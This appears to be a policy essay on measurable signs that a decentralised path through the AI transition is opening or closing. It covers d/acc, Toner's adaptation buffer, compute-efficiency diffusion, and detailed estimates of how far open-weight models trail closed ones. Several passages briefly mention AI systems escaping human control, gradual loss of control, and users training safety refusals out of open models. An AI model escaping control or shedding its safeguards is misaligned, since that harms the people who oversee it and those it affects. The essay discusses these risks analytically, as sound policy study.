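# Measurable signs that a distributed path through the AI transition is opening or closing

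## What a distributed path is and what counts as a signpost

Advanced AI means systems that approach or exceed human abilities across many kinds of work, including programming and scientific research. At any given time, a handful of developers train the most capable models, known as the frontier, and other developers reach the same abilities later. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The AI transition is the period in which advanced AI comes into use across economies, armies and governments. People who write about AI policy disagree sharply over who would need to do what to make that transition safe.

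On a distributed path through the AI transition, no single actor secures the outcome. Safety depends on many actors who have comparable capability, adopt methods that keep their own systems safe, and deploy defences against everyone else's. On the alternative paths, one developer, state or coalition gets far enough ahead, or gains enough authority over the rest, to secure the outcome for everybody, and safety depends on how well that actor chooses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents one such path, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States makes only good choices while all other countries behave as they naturally would.

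A distributed path is viable only if four conditions hold. First, followers, meaning the developers and open-weight models that reach a capability after the frontier has, must stay close behind it. Otherwise many actors will have old systems while one or two have the system that determines the outcome. Second, the inputs to AI, above all computing power, must not be controlled by a few owners, who could cut off anyone who only rents. Third, safety methods must spread about as far as capability does, since one careless developer with a dangerous model can cause the harm that others took care to prevent. Fourth, defences must be in place before dangerous capabilities reach people who would use them to do harm.

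The closer followers are to the frontier, the less time there is to prepare defences. If followers trail by three months, power is well spread, but a hospital network has only three months to prepare for whatever attacks the newest models make possible. If they trail by three years, the hospitals have time, but the leading developer is alone at the frontier for three years. A short lag can therefore be a good or bad sign for the distributed path, depending on how quickly defences are deployed, so neither measure means much without the other.

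### Where the idea comes from

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has contributed most to the political case for such a path. His programme, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, calls for technologies that shift the balance between attack and defence toward defence without giving central authorities more power. He thinks the two aims belong together because decentralised and democratic institutions thrive when defence is easy, whereas he expects easy attack to lead to a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. On this account, a society's ability to distribute power depends on how well its members can protect themselves.

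Buterin defends the combination by considering what happens when each part is missing. Spreading AI widely without favouring defence may prevent a dictatorship, but where attackers have the advantage, it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and holding power permanently. Centralising control for safety fails when the central authority is itself the danger. His example is the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have come from research that several large governments funded, and during which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Slowing technology across the board causes serious harm through delay, and it is unstable because whoever cheats most gets ahead. The resulting design rule is to build protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

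The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They said the world could build all these defences if it had half a century, but general AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three after that, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin accepts much of this and proposes legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into and uses. If something stronger proved necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies signed an approval every week, and the approval would cover all such chips or none. A distributed path can evidently include a shared way to slow AI, provided that no one party controls it. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, since whatever takes a supercomputer today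 will probably run on a laptop in five years.

Buterin (2025) returned to the question in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in Buterin's summary, leads to utopia or annihilation by 2030. A LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reproduces his preference for defences that "armor the sheep" over hunting down every wolf, which would take a hegemon with universal surveillance. One sceptic there asked why nobody had built, in advance, an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and added that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast, pre-emptive defences. The sceptic leaves open whether defences are technically possible but doubts that anyone will build and install them in time. This seems a serious point, and observers can check whether defences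 are being built and installed in time.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, reaches a related view by considering a narrower problem, the use of AI by terrorists and criminals. She begins by noting that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any level of performance that somebody has already reached falls quickly.

Policy can target either the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the time. Restricting who can build the enormous computing clusters that train them can work for a while, because there are few such clusters. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Controls on a fixed capability get harder to enforce every year. Toner compares them to a nuclear treaty in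 an imaginary world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors must watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. By her rule of thumb, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Buterin's rule of thumb is five years.

Her alternative to restricting access indefinitely is to use the delay. She calls it the adaptation buffer: the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available, in which a society can build defences. The buffer can open earlier if developers forecast a capability clearly before it arrives. Let t₁ be the date on which defenders know what is coming, t₂ the date on which the capability is widely available, and D the deployment time, meaning the time from knowing that a defence is needed to most exposed systems or people having it. Defences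 arrive in time when

D < t₂ − t₁.

Toner supports delaying t₂ by limited means, such as the existing habit of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She also wants t₁ to come sooner, through better forecasts and uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people towards making a biological weapon. Much of her essay concerns the third term in the inequality: security training for the operators of critical infrastructure, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiles of protective equipment.

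Toner acknowledges that this could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, eliminating the buffer after their release. Several threats might also arrive together within a few years. Her argument covers only misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation will help against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

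*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic list of what a society could do with the time. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider impact. Measures at the first two stages change the capability or who can get it. Measures at the last three are adaptation, which takes the spread of the capability as given and tries to reduce the damage by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the wider impact.

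The paper's running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write personalised phishing emails to a company's staff. Keeping staff contact details private helps to avoid the attack. The company can defend against it by training employees and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Planting false documents on the company's servers is a remedy, because it reduces what stolen data is worth to a foreign buyer. For an attack on critical infrastructure, the corresponding measures include better detection of intruders, AI tools that find and patch software flaws, and backup power for hospitals.

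Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they work. They expect the last step to be slow, and note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood. Unlike Toner, they extend the framework to gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. They suggest human sign-off for high-stakes decisions and ways to remove a harmful AI system from a critical role, but don't claim that these measures would be enough. The case for a distributed path is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control, and measurements of buffers and defences likewise support firmer conclusions about misuse.

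### Why progress both spreads and concentrates capability

Toner's two cost curves have a formal counterpart. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model a developer who spends i dollars on computing power for training. Hardware converts the dollars into a number of operations, b = f_h(i), and algorithms convert the operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives

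p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_c is what they call compute efficiency. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so f_c rises over time for every level of spending.

That change has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less spending, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given level of spending buys more performance, including for the richest developer. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a "Capability X" and three actors. At first, none of them can reach it. The large investor can after one round of improvement, a mid-sized company after a second, and an individual after a third. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X.

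The cost can fall very fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues identify two causes. The computation available per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for that accuracy every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost about every six and a half months. At that pace, a cost of $1,000 would fall to roughly $6 in four years, close to the observed $5.

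The model also gives the time a follower takes to match the leader. If the cost of a given performance halves every h months, and the leader's budget is k times the follower's, the follower arrives h × log₂(k) months after the leader. At the ImageNet pace, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits about 43 months, and one with a thousandth waits about 65. Language models may well have a different halving time. Because the wait grows with the logarithm of the budget ratio, even very large differences in spending delay followers by years rather than generations. A modest slowdown in efficiency gains, however, lengthens every follower's wait in proportion.

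Pilz and colleagues state three assumptions that don't fully hold, the first two of which make followers' wait to match a leader's capabilities look too short and the third too long. They first hold budgets constant, but leaders have raised theirs faster than others: GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. They also assume that every actor shares in efficiency gains, but leading developers have stopped publishing theirs. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4. Finally, they assume that actors can use only what they train themselves. Theft and the release of open-weight models both break this assumption, and an open-weight release can cut a follower's wait to the time it takes to download the model.

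Another weakness, which has grown since 2023, is that the model concerns the cost of training. Buterin observed in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and similar AI models were shifting costs from training to inference, which means running a trained model. An actor who downloads a first-rate AI model still needs chips to run it at scale, so close followers are not enough to make a distributed path if a few companies own most of the chips.

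The value of a lead also varies by field. Followers catch up where performance hits a ceiling, as it did in the early 2000s when programs passed 99% accuracy at reading handwritten digits. In zero-sum contests such as algorithmic trading, a slight advantage can win most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders will use their better models to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

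The same progress thus spreads old capabilities and concentrates new ones. The price of last year's abilities will show AI diffusing, while the record of who reaches new abilities first may show it concentrating in the same month. Anyone who offers a measurement as evidence about the distributed path has to specify which of the two trends it tracks.

### Signposts

The conditions of a distributed path are assumptions about the future, which can be watched using a method from military planning. RAND, a non-profit research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the steps. Planners list the important assumptions beneath a plan and pick out those that events could overturn within the planning period. They then define signposts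 to watch these assumptions, shaping actions to influence whether they hold, and hedging actions to prepare for their failure. A signpost is "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an ...". For example, if dinner is planned for a restaurant patio, a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title calls the assumptions worth watching "load-bearing" and says that planners need to act once they detect a signpost.

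In a weightier case from the 1993 study, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a North Atlantic gas field. The investment depended on gas prices holding. Prices depended in part on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet oil and gas to 35% of the market, and the agreement depended on poor relations with Moscow. Shell therefore had reason to watch for a political thaw in the Soviet Union long before gas prices changed.

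Clear signposts are hard to find. In one of the Army's imagined futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues point out that a single UN intervention would not establish this shift, nor would interventions in three of the next four conflicts. They treat each intervention as evidence for the shift and rely on judgement to weigh it against evidence to the contrary.

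Probability theory offers a way to put such a judgement into numbers. For the distributed path, a signpost is a measurable quantity whose value is more likely if the path is opening than if it is closing, or the reverse, and which could change a strategy. The strength of a reading is its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(reading if the path is opening) / P(reading if the path is closing).

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the path is opening has prior odds of 3 to 7. A reading that is twice as likely if the path is opening as if it isn't raises the odds to 6 to 7, which is a probability of 6/13, or about 46%. A reading that is half as likely if the path is opening lowers the probability from 30% to about 18%. A single reading needs a ratio above 7/3 to raise the probability from 30% to more than 50%.

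The ratio is an estimate, because there is no record of past AI transitions to calculate it from. It is mainly useful for making people ask how probable a reading would be if they were wrong. Some popular evidence is weak by this test. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the original training cost. The access effect makes old capabilities cheaper whether or not the frontier is pulling away, so the ratio is close to one and the claim should barely change anyone's view of whether a distributed path is opening.

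A good signpost has to be measurable, meaning that two people who hope for opposite results would record the same value. "Power is concentrating" doesn't meet this standard, but the share of the world's AI chips held by the five largest owners does, at least if those owners disclose enough.

A signpost also has to be timely. The Army's planners knew roughly how long a weapon takes to get from technical demonstration to service in the field, so a demonstration gave them years of warning. The evidence about anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war came as a surprise in battle. Dewar and colleagues advise hedging at once when the only available signpost comes that late. For AI, the warning time should be compared with the time needed to deploy a response. A warning six months before a capability spreads is of limited use to a water utility that takes two years to replace its control software.

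Resistance to gaming is harder to secure. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be genuine as well as unambiguous, and mention a buyer who insists that an offer is final, which may be a bluff. AI developers have similar reasons to slant what they report about their models, their safety practices and how they compare with rivals. An outsider's measurement should therefore generally count as stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio further from one, than the same figure in a company's announcement.

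Last, a signpost must be able to change a decision. Suppose the buffer for some hacking capability became shorter than the time hospitals and utilities need to install the matching defence. A government relying on a distributed path could then ask developers to delay open releases of that capability by a year, a shaping action in RAND's terms. It could also pay for faster installation. Or it could start building the weekly-signature chips that Buterin describes, which would be a hedge because they have to exist before anyone needs them.

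## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

Of the four conditions for a distributed path, how closely followers trail the frontier is the easiest to measure, because anyone with access to two models can give them the same tasks. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed models, which people can use only through an interface that the developer controls. Analysts express the distance either as a lag, which is how long a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the frontier does, or as a capability gap, which is the difference between their scores on the same date.

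Estimates of the general lag in 2026 range from about two to ten months, even though they draw on many of the same models. They differ mostly because analysts chose different tests and defined catching up differently.

### Epoch AI's daily comparison

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published its current general estimate in May 2026. The estimate rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A single benchmark can't serve for long, because once the best models score close to 100% it no longer separates them. Epoch AI gets round this by fitting all models and all benchmarks together, with an S-shaped curve for each benchmark:

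expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_b × (C_m − d_b))).

Here C_m is the model's capability, d_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and s_b is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Because all three are estimated together, a 2023 model tested on easy benchmarks and a 2026 model tested on hard ones can share a scale, as long as other models were tested on some of both. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

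Epoch calculated the lag for each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and published the average. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the best model at the frontier was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day in question.

Each ECI is an estimate from a limited number of test results, so Epoch uses bootstrapping to test whether a closed model is significantly better than an open one. It draws many random samples from its benchmark scores, with replacement, so each sample repeats some results and omits others. It then refits the whole index to each sample. The open model counts as having caught up if its ECI is higher than the closed model's in at least 5% of the samples.

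The pairing matters because the errors in different models' scores seem to be correlated. In Epoch's table, the upper end of the interval is nearly 8 points above the estimate for both the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and the closed GPT-5.4 Pro, as it is for many other recent models, so a sample that raises one score probably raises the other too. The two intervals (148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 155.1 to 165.4 for GPT-5.4 Pro) overlap by about four points, but because of this correlation the overlap may not mean that the models could be equal.

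By this method, the average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The 5% rule favors open models, because it counts an open model as having caught up even if it scores below the closed model in 94 out of 100 samples. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months on the same data.

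An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at around three months. The increase from three months to four is little evidence of whether the path is opening or closing. The full result for the earlier period was a lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and a gap of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The 2026 averages fall within these intervals. Epoch also changed its method. In 2025 it averaged the lag across levels of capability, whereas the newer daily average gives extra weight to long waits between open releases. The older average also covers very different periods, including one in 2024 when Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, was level with the best closed model.

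### One model, day by day

The daily method is easier to follow with real scores. These come from Epoch's May 2026 table:

| Model | Access | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

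The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April. It scored 151.60, higher than any model released before Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, 153 days earlier, so by the stricter rule the lag was about five months. It trailed the frontier model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73), by about 6 points.

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap widened to almost 8 points, though the open models hadn't changed. The lag, by contrast, grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, and then it drops. On 19 April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was still below GPT-5's score from the previous August, which put it more than eight months behind. The next day its successor, Kimi K2.6, cut the lag to five months. By 28 May, the last day of Epoch's window, the lag had grown again to more than six months. Two single readings can therefore show a large improvement or a large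 decline depending on when they fall relative to a release, and only an average over many months is a good guide to the trend.

The five-month figure also depends on which closed model we count from. Kimi K2.6 scored between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the figure counts from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score higher. Counting from the release of GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 beat, would give a lag of over eight months. Both methods are defensible because the frontier moves in jumps, but a trend line shouldn't mix them.

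### Converting months to points

Let F(t) be the frontier's score at time t. A follower with lag L has the score that the frontier had L years ago, F(t − L), so the gap is

G(t) = F(t) − F(t − L).

If the frontier rises at a steady r points a year, this becomes

G = r × L.

Epoch AI puts r at 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kimi K2.6 trailed the closed frontier by 6.13 points on its release date. Dividing that gap by 14 gives 0.44 years, or 5.3 months, close to the five months in the record of releases.

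The two figures in Epoch's headline result, a four-month lag and an 8-point gap, don't match. Under this conversion, four months correspond to 4.7 points, and 8 points to almost seven months. This is probably because the lag is measured more leniently. It counts a near-tie as catching up, while the gap is simply one estimate subtracted from the other. The six-month lag, which converts to 7 points, matches the 8-point gap better.

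The formula also shows what a lag can hide. If L stays fixed, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = F′(t) − F′(t − L).

If open-weight models stay a constant number of months behind the frontier, the gap in capability grows whenever the frontier is improving faster now than when it passed their present level. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If the rate is 14 points a year now, it was about 7 before, so a constant four-month lag would have meant a gap of roughly 2.5 points in 2023 and 4.7 in 2026. The blogger thezvi made the same observation about Moonshot's next large model in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026. He thought it was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

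When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. At that rate, an 8-point gap means closed frontier models can handle tasks about three times as long as open-weight models can. For defence against a fixed danger, the lag in months matters more than the gap in points, but the reverse is true in a contest between rivals.

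One more relation is useful for reading trends. Suppose followers gain r_o points a year, and the frontier gained r_f points a year when it passed through their present level. Then the lag changes at the rate

dL/dt = 1 − r_o / r_f.

When the closed frontier gains 14 points a year, open-weight models that gain 12 fall another 1.7 months behind each year, and those that gain only 7 fall another six months behind. A single release can shift the lag by three months, so a modest difference in speed takes years to show up.

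### Public and private benchmarks

A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points, was less favourable to open models. They trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks whose questions are public, and by 8 to 10 months on the eight whose questions the testers keep private. In both groups the lag was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and it has grown since.

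The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models are the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts once.

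Few benchmarks have been run on every important model. The analysts excluded a data point when a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first and changed the result. They delegated these judgements to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and overruled it in several cases, each time to keep a point it would have excluded. The choices are public, but another analyst might well make them differently.

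Each lag also needs a date, and the choice of date changes what the lag measures. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 could be dated to September 2024, when o1-preview was released, or to January 2025, when R1 was released. A forward-looking lag uses the starting date and measures how long open models take to match the best closed model of that date. A backward-looking lag uses the end date and measures how long ago closed models first reached the level open models have reached by then.

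Policymakers mostly want the forward-looking answer, which tells them how long they have before a new capability spreads, but it isn't available yet for recent models. Of the closed models that are three months old, only those that open models matched within three months have a recorded lag, so averaging the recorded lags would make recent lags look far too short. The 17-benchmark analysis avoids this bias by looking backward, which allows a fair comparison of 2026 with 2024. However, it leaves out any threshold that no open model has crossed. If open developers stopped releasing models, the analysis would gain no new data points, whereas Epoch's daily lag would grow by a month every month.

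The trend has some outside support. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, measured the average difference in scores between closed and open models. The difference fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost zero in February 2025, after R1's release, and has since widened to 3.3, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The sources broadly agree that early 2025 was a low point, but it is much less clear whether the lag kept growing through 2026.

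### What pushes the figures up or down

The most obvious explanation for the difference between public and private results is that developers of open models train towards the public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own estimate may be too low. If this is the whole explanation, the private figure is the better estimate, and ECI understates the lag by nearly half.

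It probably isn't the whole explanation. Private benchmarks also tend to test different things: all three in the analysis's "reasoning" category are private, so a real weakness of open models in reasoning would look the same as training to the test. Several other problems inflate the private lag in particular:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service. They run the model through another hosting company that promises not to store data. Faults in that company's set-up can lower the model's scores without anyone noticing.
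- OpenAI has had access to some material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles are only partly hidden from companies whose models take the test. Both could help closed models cross thresholds early.
- The first model past a threshold is often one that had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances to be lucky.

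Self-reported scores are a problem mainly for the public benchmarks. Of the 17 benchmarks, only six have scores from a single independent tester who ran every model under comparable conditions, and three of those six are private. Some of the older public benchmarks rely largely on developers' own figures. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, compared better with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's published results than in independent testing. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot had published results, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. On the independent index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Kimi K3 came third, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

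Safety refusals have recently made closed models harder to measure. Claude Fable 5 declines some requests for safety reasons, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. Testers then have to decide whether to measure what the model can do or what a customer gets. If they score refusals as failures, they understate the frontier's capability and its lead. Open-weight models have no such fallback, and their users can often train refusals away.

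Missing models can bias the measured lag in either direction. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, but it still had no ECI score in Epoch's May table. If it had scored above Kimi K2.6, the measured lag would have been shorter. Closed developers don't release everything they have, so every figure here describes only the public frontier and may understate the lag behind their best models.

Six to seven months seems the most sensible single estimate of the general lag in mid-2026. It is above the public-benchmark figures and below the private ones, and it agrees with Epoch's strict rule, the conversion from Epoch's 8-point gap, and thezvi's median guess of six months for Kimi K3. The lag may be longer for ordinary commercial work. The 17-benchmark analysis speculates that it is, because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers, but nobody seems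 to have measured it well.

### The same model on different scales

Tests improve as models do, so an analyst comparing 2024 with 2026 has to choose which era's tests to use, and the choice can reverse the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the June 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index to models from every year. Of 324 open models, 23 had advanced the open frontier when they came out. Their lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months, with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 3.4 months in June 2026. On this measure, open models have been steadily catching up, which contradicts the 17-benchmark analysis.

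DeepSeek V3 accounts for much of the conflict, because its lag ranges from three and a half months to nearly ten depending on which scores are used. The June 2026 index consists of tests hard enough for today's models, and on those V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, released nearly ten months earlier in March 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, used tests from the period instead and scored V3 within two points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. That would make the lag about seven and a half months. On Epoch's October 2025 scores, the first closed models to beat V3 were OpenAI's o1 previews of September 2024, which makes the lag three and a half months.

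The hard modern tests probably exaggerate the old lags, because all 2024 models score near the bottom on them, where a few lucky answers can change their ranking. If the true lag at the end of 2024 was closer to four months than ten, most of the improvement that yaroslavvb found disappears.

Gaps measured in points are even harder to compare over time than gaps measured in months. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 65 on one of its higher settings. Later that month the company replaced some of its tests, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reported a score of 53 for the same model. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put Kimi K2.6 6 points behind GPT-5.5. Nobody can tell whether a 6-point gap in October would be larger or smaller than April's unless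 they rerun the old tests.

The measured lag also depends on which models count as followers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That comparison includes China's closed models and leaves out Meta's Llama models, which led the open field for part of that time. For the period since Llama 3.1's release in July 2024, the 17-benchmark analysis gives almost the same lag for Chinese open models as for open models in general.

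### Readings from the second half of 2026

Epoch AI had not updated its general estimate of the lag by late November 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page lists only single-field results after May. These include lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the leading open model, and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest general measurement, using a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed to stay comparable over time. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best public closed model when Moonshot released its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed on 4 November, was 64 days behind, because it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Both lags are shorter than the 130 days that Raschka found for DeepSeek-R1, supposedly when the gap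 was smallest.

These figures slightly understate how far open models trail, because they measure each one when its lag was shortest. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model but was 93 days behind, scoring 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the short lag depends on one or two Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights.

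Mozilla's September report also suggests that open models are catching up. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla fitted curves to data on the length of task that models can complete and found open models about 4.4 months behind. The task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would catch up in under a year. That is hard to reconcile with the private benchmarks. Mozilla also favours open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. The extrapolation doesn't deserve much weight until another group reproduces it.

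A short lag for the best open model is also a poor guide to what most people can run. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more AI chips, so most people who download the model will have to rent computers to use it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

### Which readings would count as opening or closing

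A lag of three or four months on public benchmarks is weak evidence that a distributed path is open. Developers of open models have a strong incentive to do well on those tests, and would probably do so even if closed models were pulling ahead on everything else. A short lag on private benchmarks is stronger evidence because it is harder to achieve without real capability.

Followers could reasonably be considered close enough to indicate an opening path if their average lag on private benchmarks stayed below six months for a year, while the ECI gap stayed at or below its present 8 points. The year is necessary because one release can cut the lag by three months. The evidence would be stronger if developers in several countries met this standard, and stronger still if they did it without distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. thezvi thinks distillation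 from Claude explains part of Kimi K3's performance. A follower that needs the leader's outputs may lose ground quickly if the leader restricts them.

A lag of more than twelve months on private benchmarks, or an ECI gap of more than 14 points, would count as a sign that the distributed path is closing. The two thresholds are equivalent at the frontier's current rate of progress. By Epoch's rough conversion, a 14-point gap means that closed frontier models can complete tasks about seven times as long as open-weight models can. If the lag held steady while the gap grew, open-weight models would still make frontier capabilities widely available after the same delay, but they would be a weaker check on whoever led.

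The readings so far are between these thresholds. Private benchmarks showed a lag of 8 to 10 months in the first half of 2026, and the lag had been growing since early 2025, which suggests that the distributed path is closing. Later public figures suggest that it is opening, but nobody has yet published a private-benchmark estimate that includes Kimi K3.1 Pro. A clear drop below six months would be a good sign for the spread of capability, but it would also shorten Toner's adaptation buffer.

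## How long it takes others to reproduce a new capability

A general index can't tell a hospital when criminals will have a particular hacking skill. For that, an analyst has to pick one capability, record when a frontier model first showed it, and wait for a follower to do the same. The result is a reproduction time:

R(c, m) = t_follower(c, m) − t_frontier(c, m),

where c is the capability and m is the rule for deciding that a model has it. Much of the disagreement over reproduction times turns out to be about m.

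A single capability can take more or less time to reproduce than the lag on an index such as the ECI, which Epoch AI put at four months for early 2026. An index combines many abilities, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, rated the model's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but its cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so it was six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a month later, was strong overall but weak at hacking.

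Selection also matters, because people tend to name a capability after a leading developer has made a sudden advance in it. The time needed to copy that advance depends on how hard it is to work out, and a follower that knows what to aim for can concentrate its training there and neglect other capabilities. A four-month lag on an index is therefore a poor forecast of the lag for any single capability.

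### Reasoning models

The 17-benchmark analysis described above found a lag of 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. SemiAnalysis gives 8.5 months for what looks like the same event. R1 was still 12.1 points short of o1 on SemiAnalysis's tests, so it counted the gap as closed only when DeepSeek released an improved version, R1-0528, in May 2025.

The two analyses define "matched" differently. Under the threshold count, R1 needed to pass only some of o1-preview's levels on separate benchmarks to produce a 4.3-month lag, and the levels it failed to reach didn't lengthen that figure. SemiAnalysis instead combined all its tests into one score. It scaled each benchmark so that the best model of the period scored 100, and then took the plain average:

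S(model) = (1/n) × Σ 100 × (model's score on benchmark b) / (best score on benchmark b),

where the sum runs over the n benchmarks. A follower matches the leader only when its average is at least as high.

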